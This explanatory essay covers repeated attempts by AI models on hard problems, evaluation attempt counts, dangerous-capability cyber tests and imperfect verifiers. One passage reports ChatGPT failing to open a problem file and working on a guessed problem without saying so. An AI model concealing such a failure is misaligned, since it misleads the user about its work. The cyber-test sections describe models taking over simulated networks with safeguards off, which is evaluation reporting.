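On 10 July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which several mathematicians had posed independently in the 1970s. The conjecture says that every graph without a bridge (an edge whose removal would disconnect part of the graph) has a collection of cycles, or closed loops, that together use each edge exactly twice. In the graph formed by a cube's corners and edges, the outlines of the six faces are such a collection, because every edge borders two faces.

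The proof is short. Thomas Bloom, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, said that it "could have been discovered in the 1980s" and traced its main ideas back at least to a 1983 paper. In Howlett (2026), *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so an easy solution can go unnoticed and the problem keeps its reputation. Bloom imagines a mathematician trying the natural version of the key step, seeing it fail, and moving on because they had expected to fail anyway.

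Something similar may have happened with the unit distance conjecture. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who commented on the disproof for OpenAI, said that belief in the conjecture had probably held people back. She thinks the experts who studied the disproof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one.

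These are informed opinions, but the mathematicians formed them after seeing the solutions, which makes a problem look easier. Nobody measured how much effort the reputation discouraged, and the cycle double cover conjecture had received a good deal of attention. The remarks are also about people doing mathematics themselves. A reputation for difficulty could make people stop sooner when they use a model too, since someone who expects failure needs fewer failed attempts to conclude that the model can't solve the problem. But a well-publicised success can have the opposite effect. Mitra had tried earlier models on research problems without success, and tried again because of the unit distance result.

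### The cycle double cover prompt

A model can also stop early by itself. According to Howlett, many mathematicians have described models that avoid looking for a new proof by pointing out that people have already tried and failed. This evidence is anecdotal too, but OpenAI wrote its prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture as if models do give up this way.

In *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*, OpenAI told the model to assume that a complete proof existed and not to answer that the conjecture was open. The model could look up standard theorems but not search for a solution. Partial results and explanations of why the problem was hard would not count. The model was to keep starting new rounds of work when its approaches failed, and to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up.

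Much of the prompt tells the model how to organise the search. The model could run up to 64 agents at once. OpenAI told it to start them on very different approaches and to keep most of them unaware of which approach currently looked best, so that they would not all settle on the same attractive but incomplete idea. If an approach came to depend on a missing step as hard as the conjecture itself, the model had to mark it as blocked and return to it only with a new idea. Other agents had to look for errors in every proposed proof.

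Sutherland says most of the prompt is meant to make the model put in the necessary effort. According to The Decoder, the run took just under an hour, so the eight-hour minimum never applied. The minimum might still have stopped the model from quitting after ten minutes, but we can't tell from a single successful run.

The other instructions could explain the success just as well. Running 64 agents at once is something like making repeated attempts. If each agent had worked independently and had a 5 percent chance of finding the key idea, there would have been a 96 percent chance that at least one found it, even if none was unusually persistent. The instruction to assume a proof also kept the model from looking for a counterexample. That helped because the conjecture is true, but on the unit distance conjecture, which is false, the same instruction would have led the model to look for a proof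 that doesn't exist. OpenAI succeeded on that problem with a prompt that Mitra describes as hardly more complex than a request to solve it, so a model does not always need to be told to persist.

The prompt's pass rate is also unknown. One success in one run is consistent with any pass rate above about 2.5 percent, and if there were earlier failed runs, the rate could be even lower. To isolate the effect of persistence, OpenAI would have to run the same model many times with the full prompt and as many times without the instructions about giving up, using the same agents and budget. If those instructions raised the pass rate from 10 to 50 percent, 20 runs of each version would probably be enough to detect the increase.

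### How models judge their own chances

Experiments suggest that models don't often abandon solvable problems because they underestimate themselves. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident on average, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve.

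In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline a series of nine tasks, each chosen so that the model had an even chance of being able to solve it. They earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Even after seeing their earlier results, all the models put their chances above 50 percent. Some, including several Claude Sonnet models, learned to decline more tasks and earned more as a result. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many tasks.

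Newer models also overestimate their success. Suvarna and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of terminal tasks and 15 on a harder set, while the small Qwen3.5-9B did so by 38 and 41 points. All these experiments used ordinary programming or terminal tasks, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a famous open problem. The results therefore don't contradict the mathematicians' anecdotes, but they are evidence against a general tendency to give up.

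Overconfidence can also cause early stopping when a model wrongly believes it has finished and submits its answer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models continue after submitting. In one version of the experiment, the software replied only that it had saved the answer, and invited the model to refine it or try something different. After the first submission, the share of runs with at least one correct submission rose by 12.7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro and by 9.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects.

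Part of such a gain can come from extra guesses, since a run counted as successful if any submission was correct. But on SWE-Bench Pro, models that reached a correct answer generally kept it, so counting only the last submission gave the same result. The models had therefore submitted wrong programs that they could fix without being told of any error. This supports the claim that models stop too early better than the anecdotes do, although the models were continuing one attempt rather than starting new ones.

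### The time it takes to read a failure

A failed attempt at an open problem can produce pages of plausible mathematics that only an expert can judge. In *More on AI and math*, a researcher in economics and computation describes trying ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on two of their own open problems. One is to find an algorithm that designs the best mechanism (a set of rules for making a group decision) of a certain kind. The other is to work out how to compute an equilibrium in simple security games.

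The model could not open the file containing the first problem. It did not report this and spent a long time working on its guess at what the problem was. The author had asked it to triple-check its work before replying, which may have prolonged the mistake. Once the model had the right problem, it made partial progress that the author compared to a week's work by a competent doctoral student. It also found some approaches and special cases for the second problem, but it solved neither problem.

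The author admits they didn't check all of this partial work carefully. Twenty attempts would produce 20 such sets of notes to read, some with errors that only a specialist would notice. The author doesn't give the number of attempts or say that reading time was the reason for stopping, so the post illustrates the burden of checking but doesn't prove that this burden makes people quit.

An update to the post reports that the main variant of the first problem has since been solved, but not whether a person or a model solved it. The problem was therefore solvable when ChatGPT failed, but the later solution does not show whether ChatGPT could have solved it with more attempts.

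Automatic checking removes most of this burden. On FrontierMath: Open Problems, a mathematician looks at an answer only after a program has accepted it. Yet Epoch AI makes just four attempts per problem, so reading time can't be the only reason for stopping early.

### Evaluations with one to five attempts

Most evaluations aim to measure a model's average score, and a few attempts per problem are enough for that because good and bad luck on different problems partly cancel out. But readers go wrong when they treat the unsolved problems as ones the model can't solve. Suppose ten of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems had a pass rate of 5 percent. With four attempts at each, a model would solve about two of them on average, and the other eight would look the same as problems that have no solution.

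The table shows three evaluations and the 95 percent upper bound on the pass rate for a problem on which every attempt fails.

| Evaluation | Attempts per problem | Limit for each attempt | Upper bound if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 1 | $300 or 72 hours | 95% |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 4 | 1 million output tokens | 53% |
| McFadyen and colleagues, each version of the experiment | 5 | 5 to 30 million tokens in total | 45% |

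Some definitions make rare successes even harder to see. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as one a model can "reach" if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. This rule guards against lucky guesses, but a task with a 5 percent pass rate would meet it only 2 percent of the time, and one with a 30 percent pass rate would miss it more than half the time. The measure is useful for comparing what models can do fairly reliably, but it leaves out nearly all rarely solved problems.

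An evaluation can also end each attempt too early. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million total tokens, scores on FrontierMath rose by an average of 11.7 percentage points. That figure is rough, because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models. Scores on the software tasks rose much less when budgets were raised above the usual ones (0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.3 on TerminalBench), but those usual budgets were already large.

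More attempts at the old limit might not have found the same solutions, because some may need more than 1 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at lower token limits than most of the newer ones did. A limit that was more than enough for 2025 models may therefore stop later models before they reach a solution.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

In most benchmarks, missing a rare success only slightly understates a model's ability, but in a test of dangerous capabilities it can make the model look safer than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that models solved about 8 percent of its cybersecurity tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and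 never more than $60.

Evaluators can also miss a success by making too few attempts. In a test called The Last Ones, a model must take over the simulated network of a small company. No model had managed this before April 2026, when the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten attempts. If the institute had made only one of those attempts, chosen at random, it would have had a 70 percent chance of recording a failure. With four of them, the chance of seeing no success would still have been about 17 percent. The model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, which means about 18 in the seven that failed. Reporting this partial progress, rather than only "not solved", can warn readers that success may be close.

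The AI Security Institute then built Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a median cost of $168, and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, at $429.

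Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely with a pass rate below 78 percent, so a few attempts were enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could do the task reliably under the test conditions. Those conditions were favourable because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which is much harder to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, but does not give the number of attempts. If Sol made 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, the upper bound on its pass rate would be 22 percent. Even at a pass rate of 5 percent, someone who could make 20 attempts would have a 64 percent chance of at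 least one success.

However, a low pass rate gives some protection against real attacks. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed action in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an attacker may not get 20 attempts at the same network. In mathematics, by contrast, failed attempts don't make a conjecture harder to prove. A rare success is therefore less worrying when failures have consequences, which a simulation without defenders can't measure.

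### How to report that a model failed

A report that a model did not solve a problem should give the number of completed attempts, the budget for each and the upper bound on the pass rate. For a failure on FrontierMath: Open Problems, this takes two sentences: "The model failed all four attempts, each with up to 1 million output tokens. The 95 percent upper bound on its pass rate in this setup is 53 percent." The bound would be 2.2 percent for each of the ten FrontierMath problems on which GPT-5 failed 132 times. Readers who see only "not solved" for both can't tell that the second result is far stronger.

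The number should include only completed attempts. An infrastructure fault interrupted a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, and the institute rightly did not count it as a failure. An attempt that runs out of tokens does count, because the token budget is part of the setup, but evaluators should report how many attempts ended that way. If most did, a larger budget may be worth trying before more attempts with the same budget. If the model usually submitted a wrong answer with plenty of budget left, a larger budget alone is less likely to help.

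The report should also state the exact model, its tools and the method of checking answers, since the bound applies only to that combination. The AI Security Institute asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and says that some organisations now do so, but not consistently. McFadyen and colleagues go further and recommend showing the score at every budget up to the limit. If the score is still rising at the limit, the evaluation probably stopped too soon.

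Informal accounts would benefit from the same details. Mitra gives the model and its reasoning setting, which is more than many people do, but not the number of attempts. Including it would have taken only a few more words.

### How many abandoned problems could the model have solved?

Most of the problems people abandon may be out of reach. Bloom expects AI to settle more conjectures that need only existing theory, patience and belief, but thinks these are probably a small proportion of open problems. Nobody knows in advance which ones they are. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had missed something, but guessed that such cases would not be so rare.

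The stories of stopping too early are a biased sample. The cycle double cover conjecture became an example of what persistence can achieve because a model proved it. *Scientific American* is unlikely to write about someone who makes 50 more attempts at an obscure problem and fails each time, and companies rarely publish their failures.

Two of Epoch AI's experiments come closer to measuring how often further attempts would succeed. In one, GPT-5 made 100 more attempts at each of ten FrontierMath problems that no model had solved. It solved none, although some may have been faulty. In the other, GPT-6 Astra retried 58 Erdős conjectures that it had failed to resolve in the benchmark run, making an average of two further attempts at each, some with larger budgets. It resolved two conjectures, or about 3 percent.

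In both cases, most of the problems stayed unsolved. But neither experiment measured how often people stop too early in ordinary use, where problems are more varied and may get only one or two attempts. To find out, researchers could collect problems that people had abandoned after a few failures and run the same model on each one 100 more times in the same setup. A model with a 5 percent pass rate on a problem would almost certainly solve it at least once in those runs. The share of problems solved would show how often the first few failures had been misleading.

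## How is a rare correct answer recognised among many wrong ones?

A model with a 5 percent pass rate on an abandoned problem would produce about five correct answers and 95 wrong ones in 100 more runs. The correct answers are useful only if somebody can identify them. A test suite or a proof checker may do this automatically. Without one, the person who asked has little reason to prefer any of the 100 answers.

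### The arithmetic of an imperfect verifier

Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. At a pass rate of 5 percent, 1,000 attempts contain about 50 right answers and 950 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 45 of the right answers and 95 of the wrong ones, so only 32 percent of the 140 accepted answers are right. At a pass rate of 1 percent, it accepts 9 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so 8 percent of the accepted answers are right.

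If the verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, the share of accepted answers that are right is

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The table gives this share for a verifier that accepts 90 percent of right answers.

| Pass rate p | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

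The share of accepted answers that are right depends much more on the verifier's false positive rate, f, than on how many right answers it accepts. At a pass rate of 5 percent and an f of 10 percent, accepting every right answer instead of 90 percent of them would raise the share only from 32 to 34 percent. Cutting f to 1 percent would raise it from 32 to 83 percent. When a verifier rejects a right answer, the model can usually produce another with more attempts, but more attempts also produce more false positives. On a rarely solved problem, the false positive rate therefore has to be well below the pass rate for an accepted answer to be reliable.

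*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that returns one of the accepted answers at random, or nothing if the verifier accepts none. With one model and n attempts, the chance that such a system returns a right answer is

(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n), where s = tp + f(1 − p)

For the verifier above and a pass rate of 5 percent, this chance is 4.5 percent with one attempt, 25 percent with ten and 32 percent with 100. After that it stops rising, although pass@100 is 99.4 percent.

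A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Another verifier with the same error rates would keep about 40 of the 45 right answers but only nine or ten of the 95 wrong ones, so 81 percent of the remaining answers would be right. Running the same verifier twice may achieve much less. Suppose it accepts the same 95 wrong answers every time but rejects right answers at random. A second pass then removes a tenth of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, and the share of right answers falls from 32 to 30 percent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves more generally that repeated checking can help or hurt, depending on how consistently the verifier makes each kind of mistake.

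### Why majority voting fails

When answers are short, such as a number or a letter, one can pick the most common one without a verifier. Researchers call this majority voting, although the winning answer may have less than half the votes.

Suppose the right answer comes up in 5 percent of attempts, a tempting wrong answer comes up in 30 percent, and the other answers are scattered. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that the chance of the vote choosing the right answer is below

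e^(−N(√w − √p)²)

where N is the number of attempts and w is the wrong answer's share. Here the squared difference is about 0.105. With 30 attempts, the chance is at most 4.3 percent, which is already worse than the 5 percent chance of a single attempt. With 100 attempts it is at most 0.003 percent. Over the same range, the chance that the right answer appears somewhere among the attempts rises from 79 to 99.4 percent.

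When the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, voting gets worse with more attempts, because a larger sample makes that answer more likely to win. Bay and Yearick prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) that, as the number of attempts grows, voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. They checked this on 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The right answer appeared at least once for 88 percent of the problems, but the vote was right for only 45 percent and hardly improved after 64 attempts.

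However, in the same data, a right answer could win the vote without being the answer in most attempts. The model was right more than half the time on only 20 percent of the problems, so more than half of the successful votes came from problems it usually got wrong. On those problems, the wrong attempts were split among enough different answers for the right one to come first. A right answer that appears in only 5 percent of attempts can win in the same way if each wrong answer is even rarer. When only two answers are possible, all the wrong attempts give the same answer. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a bound for this case, by which a right answer with a 5 percent chance per attempt has at most about a 1 percent chance of winning a vote of 11 attempts.

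Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting does harm. Two small models answered each of 198 graduate-level science questions about 64 times. Compared with a single answer, a vote among 64 lowered the chance of being right on 57 percent of the questions for one model and 66 percent for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34 to 37 percent and from 27 to 31 percent, because a question that the model gets right 5 percent of the time can lose only 5 percentage points, while one that it gets right 40 percent of the time can gain 60. Voting tends to make fairly common correct answers more likely to be chosen and rare ones less likely.

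Strong agreement among the attempts was not a reliable sign that the vote could be trusted. On the multiple-choice questions with the most agreement, the most common answer was right 53 percent of the time for one of Bahuguna's models and 29 percent for the other. The model's confidence in its chosen letter was no better a guide, since on any one question it was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

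Voting is good enough when problems are easy for the model. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), three larger models gave four answers to each problem in a set of school arithmetic problems. The vote was right 96.9 percent of the time, and at least one answer was right 99.0 percent of the time, so a better method of choosing could add at most 2.1 percentage points. No method of choosing can help when every answer is wrong. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that this was true in 57 percent of the cases where a vote among 16 answers was wrong.

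### The ceiling that false positives impose

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave the first full account of this limit for programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, originally titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They asked whether a weak model could match a strong model by writing programs until one passed the tests.

The experiments used two sets of simple programming tasks, each with an ordinary test suite and a much more thorough one. The ordinary tests served as the verifier, and the thorough tests showed which of the accepted programs were correct. On the first set, every model wrote at least 200 programs per task. One task was to pick out the positive numbers in a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed the ordinary tests, because they contained no decimals, but failed the thorough ones.

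Weaker models produced more of these false positives. For several of them, a program that passed the tests was less likely to be correct than a single attempt by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, so they can't catch up with GPT-4o however many attempts they make.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the models they compared, even if the attempts were free. For some models and penalties, it was best not to try at all. The worked example shows why. If 32 percent of the answers its verifier accepts are right, each accepted answer loses 2.4 on average at a penalty of 4.

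False positives also became more common as the number of attempts grew. A program that first passes after 50 tries usually belongs to a hard task, where few programs pass and those that do are more likely to be wrong. Anyone who keeps trying a rarely solved problem faces this higher risk. The rise was much slower for some model families, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

The ceiling is specific to the tests used, and better tests would raise it. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. The paper exempts proof checkers because they accept no wrong proofs, so a model can keep trying without accumulating false positives.

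### Combining weak verifiers

If one verifier is too unreliable, combining several different ones may work better. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Weaver, a system that combines 33 verifiers. Some are language models that judge answers, and others are reward models, which are trained to score answers.

Some verifiers are much better than others, so Weaver estimates how accurate each one is. It first turns each verifier's scores into votes of "right" or "wrong". If two verifiers make independent mistakes, how often they agree depends only on how accurate each one is and how common right answers are. Weaver needs known answers for only about 1 percent of the questions to estimate how common right answers are. It then calculates each verifier's accuracy from the agreement rates of many pairs, and combines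 the votes by Bayes' rule, which gives more accurate verifiers more weight.

The table gives the average accuracy on four benchmarks when Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

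The unweighted average was hardly better than taking the first answer, so the gain came from the weighting as well as the number of verifiers. A small model trained to imitate Weaver's scores kept about 98 percent of Weaver's accuracy with far less computation.

When a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the answers, Weaver reached 70.0 percent using only small verifiers, and a perfect verifier reached 97.4 percent. A perfect verifier probably did better with this weaker model than with the larger one because three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and 100 varied guesses nearly always include the right letter. The fourth benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems, gives a fairer comparison. On it, the small model was right 49.8 percent of the time with one answer, 80.0 percent with Weaver and 99.2 percent with a perfect verifier. Weaver therefore recovered about 61 percent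 of the possible gain, compared with about 75 percent for the larger model.

These good results come mostly from questions where right answers are common. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver has trouble with harder competition problems from the 2024 AIMO contest because few of the answers are right. They also found that each additional verifier helped less, since verifiers tend to share biases on hard examples. Weaver raises the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues described but doesn't remove it, and it helps least on rarely solved problems.

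### Small models on terminal tasks

Suvarna and colleagues separated the ability to find a solution from the ability to recognise one. They used terminal tasks, such as repairing software or setting up a server, from two benchmarks, TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). They tested two models with about 9 billion parameters each, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, and the much larger GLM-5.2. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks.

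Tmax-9B solved 84.0 percent of TBLite tasks with 32 attempts at each, while GLM-5.2 solved 72.8 percent with one attempt. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two scores were almost equal.

| Model | TBLite, 1 attempt | TBLite, 32 attempts | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 1 attempt | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% | 21.6% | 56.2% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% | 31.5% | 61.8% |
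| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% | 62.3% | not stated |

The scores for 32 attempts rely on the benchmark's tests to identify the successful attempt. Someone using the model for real work may have no such tests. So Suvarna and colleagues took the 32 attempts that Qwen3.5-9B made at each task and had each model rate them by reading the record of commands and results. The highest-rated attempt became the answer.

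| Who chose among Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts | Score on TBLite | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Gap recovered on TBLite | Gap recovered on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% | 28% | 41% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% | 31% | 45% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% | 53% | 65% |
| Benchmark's own tests | 85.0% | 56.2% | 100% | 100% |

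The "gap recovered" is the share of the difference between random and perfect choice that a model's choices made up. Even when GLM-5.2 chose among the small model's 32 attempts, it picked a right answer on only 64.6 percent of TBLite tasks, less than it achieved by attempting each task once itself. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, choosing among the small model's attempts solved 44.0 percent of tasks, compared with 62.3 percent for a single attempt by GLM-5.2. Repeated attempts with the small model therefore beat one attempt with the large model only if good tests are available.

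The difficulty is clearest on the Terminal-Bench task that Qwen3.5-9B solved once in 32 attempts. When Qwen judged its own attempts, it rated 31 of the 32 as successes, so its choice was right about 3 percent of the time, no better than picking at random. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, picked the one success every time from the same 32 records.

The judges read the records but did not run anything. A judge that wrote its own tests and ran them on the finished work might do better, and Suvarna and colleagues suggest this as a next step.

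Their third measure was whether a model can predict its success before starting, which would help in deciding which tasks deserve more attempts. All three models overestimated their chances. Tmax-9B did so by 22 and 24 percentage points on the two benchmarks, which placed it between GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen had estimated an 88 percent chance of success on the Terminal-Bench task that it failed 32 times. On TBLite the researchers also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (lower is better). GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. The small models' predictions were therefore less useful than always answering "50 percent", which would score no worse than 0.25.

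### Twenty runs on the Leipzig questions

The terminal tasks came with tests, and the same models could solve many of them in one attempt. In research mathematics, correct answers can be much rarer, and wrong ones take longer to spot. In spring 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions, most of them at a workshop in Leipzig. Each question has a single answer, such as a number or a formula, that should be very hard to guess. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) reports how three models did when they attempted each question 20 times.

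| Model | Runs | Runs with an answer | Correct runs | Share of answers that were right | Questions solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,000 | 1,389 | 1,043 | 75% | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,000 | 832 | 406 | 49% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,000 | 1,306 | 294 | 23% | 44 |

Claude Opus 4.7 solved more questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro despite having far fewer correct runs, because many of its successes were rare. It answered 20 of its 44 solved questions correctly in only one to four of the 20 runs. GPT-5.5 and Gemini each had 12 such questions. All of these count as solved because the answer key identifies the correct answers. A mathematician without the key would have had 1,306 answers from Claude, of which 1,012 were wrong.

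Stump and colleagues don't report how well a majority vote would have done. It might have found some of the rare right answers, because when the answer is a formula or a large number, wrong answers can differ from one another in many ways. But where Claude made the same mistake in five runs and was right in two, the vote would have selected the mistake.

The answer key needed correcting too. A review with AI models led the contributors to revise 12 questions and remove three. During the later runs they corrected four answers, changing three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given, which the old key would have marked wrong. A rare answer that disagrees with the key is usually a mistake, but in a few cases the key is wrong.

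Rare successes can be worth finding. In September 2026, newer models attempted each of the 100 questions once. All had web search, and nearly all could also run programs. The best model solved 91, and four questions were not solved by any model. Weaker models had solved two of those four in the spring, when they had 20 attempts each.

### One known software flaw, 100 runs

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) describes a similar test on a single problem. Heelan gave OpenAI's model o3 a section of the Linux operating system that contained a flaw Heelan had already found, and asked it 100 times to look for flaws of that type. The model reported the known flaw in eight runs, reported no flaw in 66 and raised a false alarm in 28. The published figures add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off. At that success rate, a set of ten runs would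 miss the flaw entirely about 43 percent of the time.

About 22 percent of the reports were right. If o3 had raised a false alarm in each of the 66 runs where it reported nothing, the share would have been only about 8 percent. The prompt had strongly encouraged o3 to report nothing when in doubt, although Heelan didn't know whether this helped. When Heelan supplied much more code, o3 found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. But another run reported a similar, previously unknown flaw, which turned out to be real. Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about one to 50.

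Heelan could recognise the new flaw because an expert can check a specific report against the code. But some of o3's earlier reports on the known flaw had pointed out a weakness in the obvious repair that Heelan had missed, and Heelan noticed this only when going back to them later. With so many false alarms, Heelan could not be sure of having read each report carefully enough to spot it the first time. Replying to a reader, Heelan argued that it doesn't matter if 99 percent of a model's output is nonsense, provided there is a way to filter it.

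### Tests, model judges, Lean and experts

Each kind of filter makes different mistakes.

| Verifier | Wrong answers it may accept | Right answers it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Programs that fail only in situations the tests leave out | Programs that break an unstated requirement in the tests |
| Model judge | Plausible answers, especially with errors the judge would make itself | Unusual but correct solutions |
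| Lean | Proofs of a wrongly stated theorem | Correct arguments that the model did not manage to formalise |
| Human expert | Answers with an error the expert overlooks | Answers that contradict a faulty answer key |

Tests take little time and compute to run, but someone has to write them, and tests written by a model may not distinguish right programs from wrong ones. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a small programming model wrote up to 500 programs for each task, and the researchers used model-written tests to choose among them. Even with the best possible use of the test results, accuracy was 5 to 19 percentage points below the share of tasks with at least one correct program. On many tasks, right and wrong programs gave the same results on every test, so no method of counting those results could tell them apart.

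Model judges can assess work that has no tests, such as a proof in ordinary language, but they can miss an error even after restating the condition it violates. *Verification Beats Voting* gives an example in which a model checked its own work on an altered arithmetic problem. In the problem, Sara earns money for mowing the lawn, but only after the first four times. The model copied this condition word for word, then approved a solution in which she was paid for every mowing. This suggests that a judge needs to be stronger than the model it checks.

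Asking the judge a narrower question may also help. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a model first proposes specific errors in a solution, then checks whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate it. On solutions to research-level problems, this raised the same model's score for distinguishing valid and invalid solutions from 0.68 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge that scores 0.90 can still accept many wrong solutions when nearly all the solutions are wrong.

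*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how a weak judge can ruin an automated system's whole run. The system builds each new step on results the judge has approved, so false lemmas accumulate. The notes therefore recommend spending more computation on checking answers as well as on producing them.

Lean comes closest to removing false positives. Apart from bugs in Lean, which Epoch AI expects to matter very rarely, the main risk is a mistake in the theorem's statement. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the 68 statements came from an existing Google collection and AI wrote the other 18. Epoch AI says that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. More attempts don't reduce this risk, because if a misstated conjecture is easier than the real one, a model that keeps trying is quite likely to prove it, and Lean will accept the proof.

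People therefore need to read the statement, but not the proof. For example, Reservoir, an index of Lean software, lists a formal proof of a weaker form of the unit distance result. According to its description, readers should check a single short file, which defines the number of unit distances and states the theorem. If both are stated correctly, readers can leave the rest to the proof checker.

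Formal proofs can be enormous. The 18-page disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 1.2 million lines in Lean, about 67,000 per page. A model wrote the Lean proof, and plby's online repository *Erdos90* includes the original version.

Requiring a formal proof can lower an already low pass rate. Suppose a model finds the right argument in 5 percent of attempts but completes the Lean proof in only a fifth of those, so its pass rate with Lean is 1 percent. In 100 attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one proof, and that proof will be right. With the imperfect verifier from the start of this section, the same model would never have more than a 32 percent chance of returning a right answer. If attempts cost the same with either method, Lean becomes the better choice after about 40 attempts.

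Experts can judge things that no program can, including whether a result is interesting and whether its ideas are new. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked OpenAI's disproof, wrote a shorter version and traced its main ideas to earlier work. Few results will get that much attention. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that AI can now produce papers much faster than people can referee them.

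A verifier that is too weak to trust can still save an expert a lot of reading. At a pass rate of 1 percent, an expert reading 1,000 answers in random order would need to read about 91 on average to reach the first right one. If a verifier first filtered the answers, accepting 90 percent of the right ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones, the expert would need to read about 11 of those it accepted.

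## What does persistence cost, and when should one stop?

An expert saves time by reading 11 answers instead of 91, and on a rarely solved problem that time can cost more than the attempts. Whether to keep trying depends on the cost of checking and of each attempt, the pass rate, and the value of a solution.

### The expected cost of a solution

Let c be the price of one attempt and h the price of checking its answer. Suppose someone makes attempts one at a time and stops at the first success. The first attempt costs c + h. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the person then faces the same expected cost again. The expected cost E is therefore

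E = c + h + (1 − p)E, which gives E = (c + h) / p

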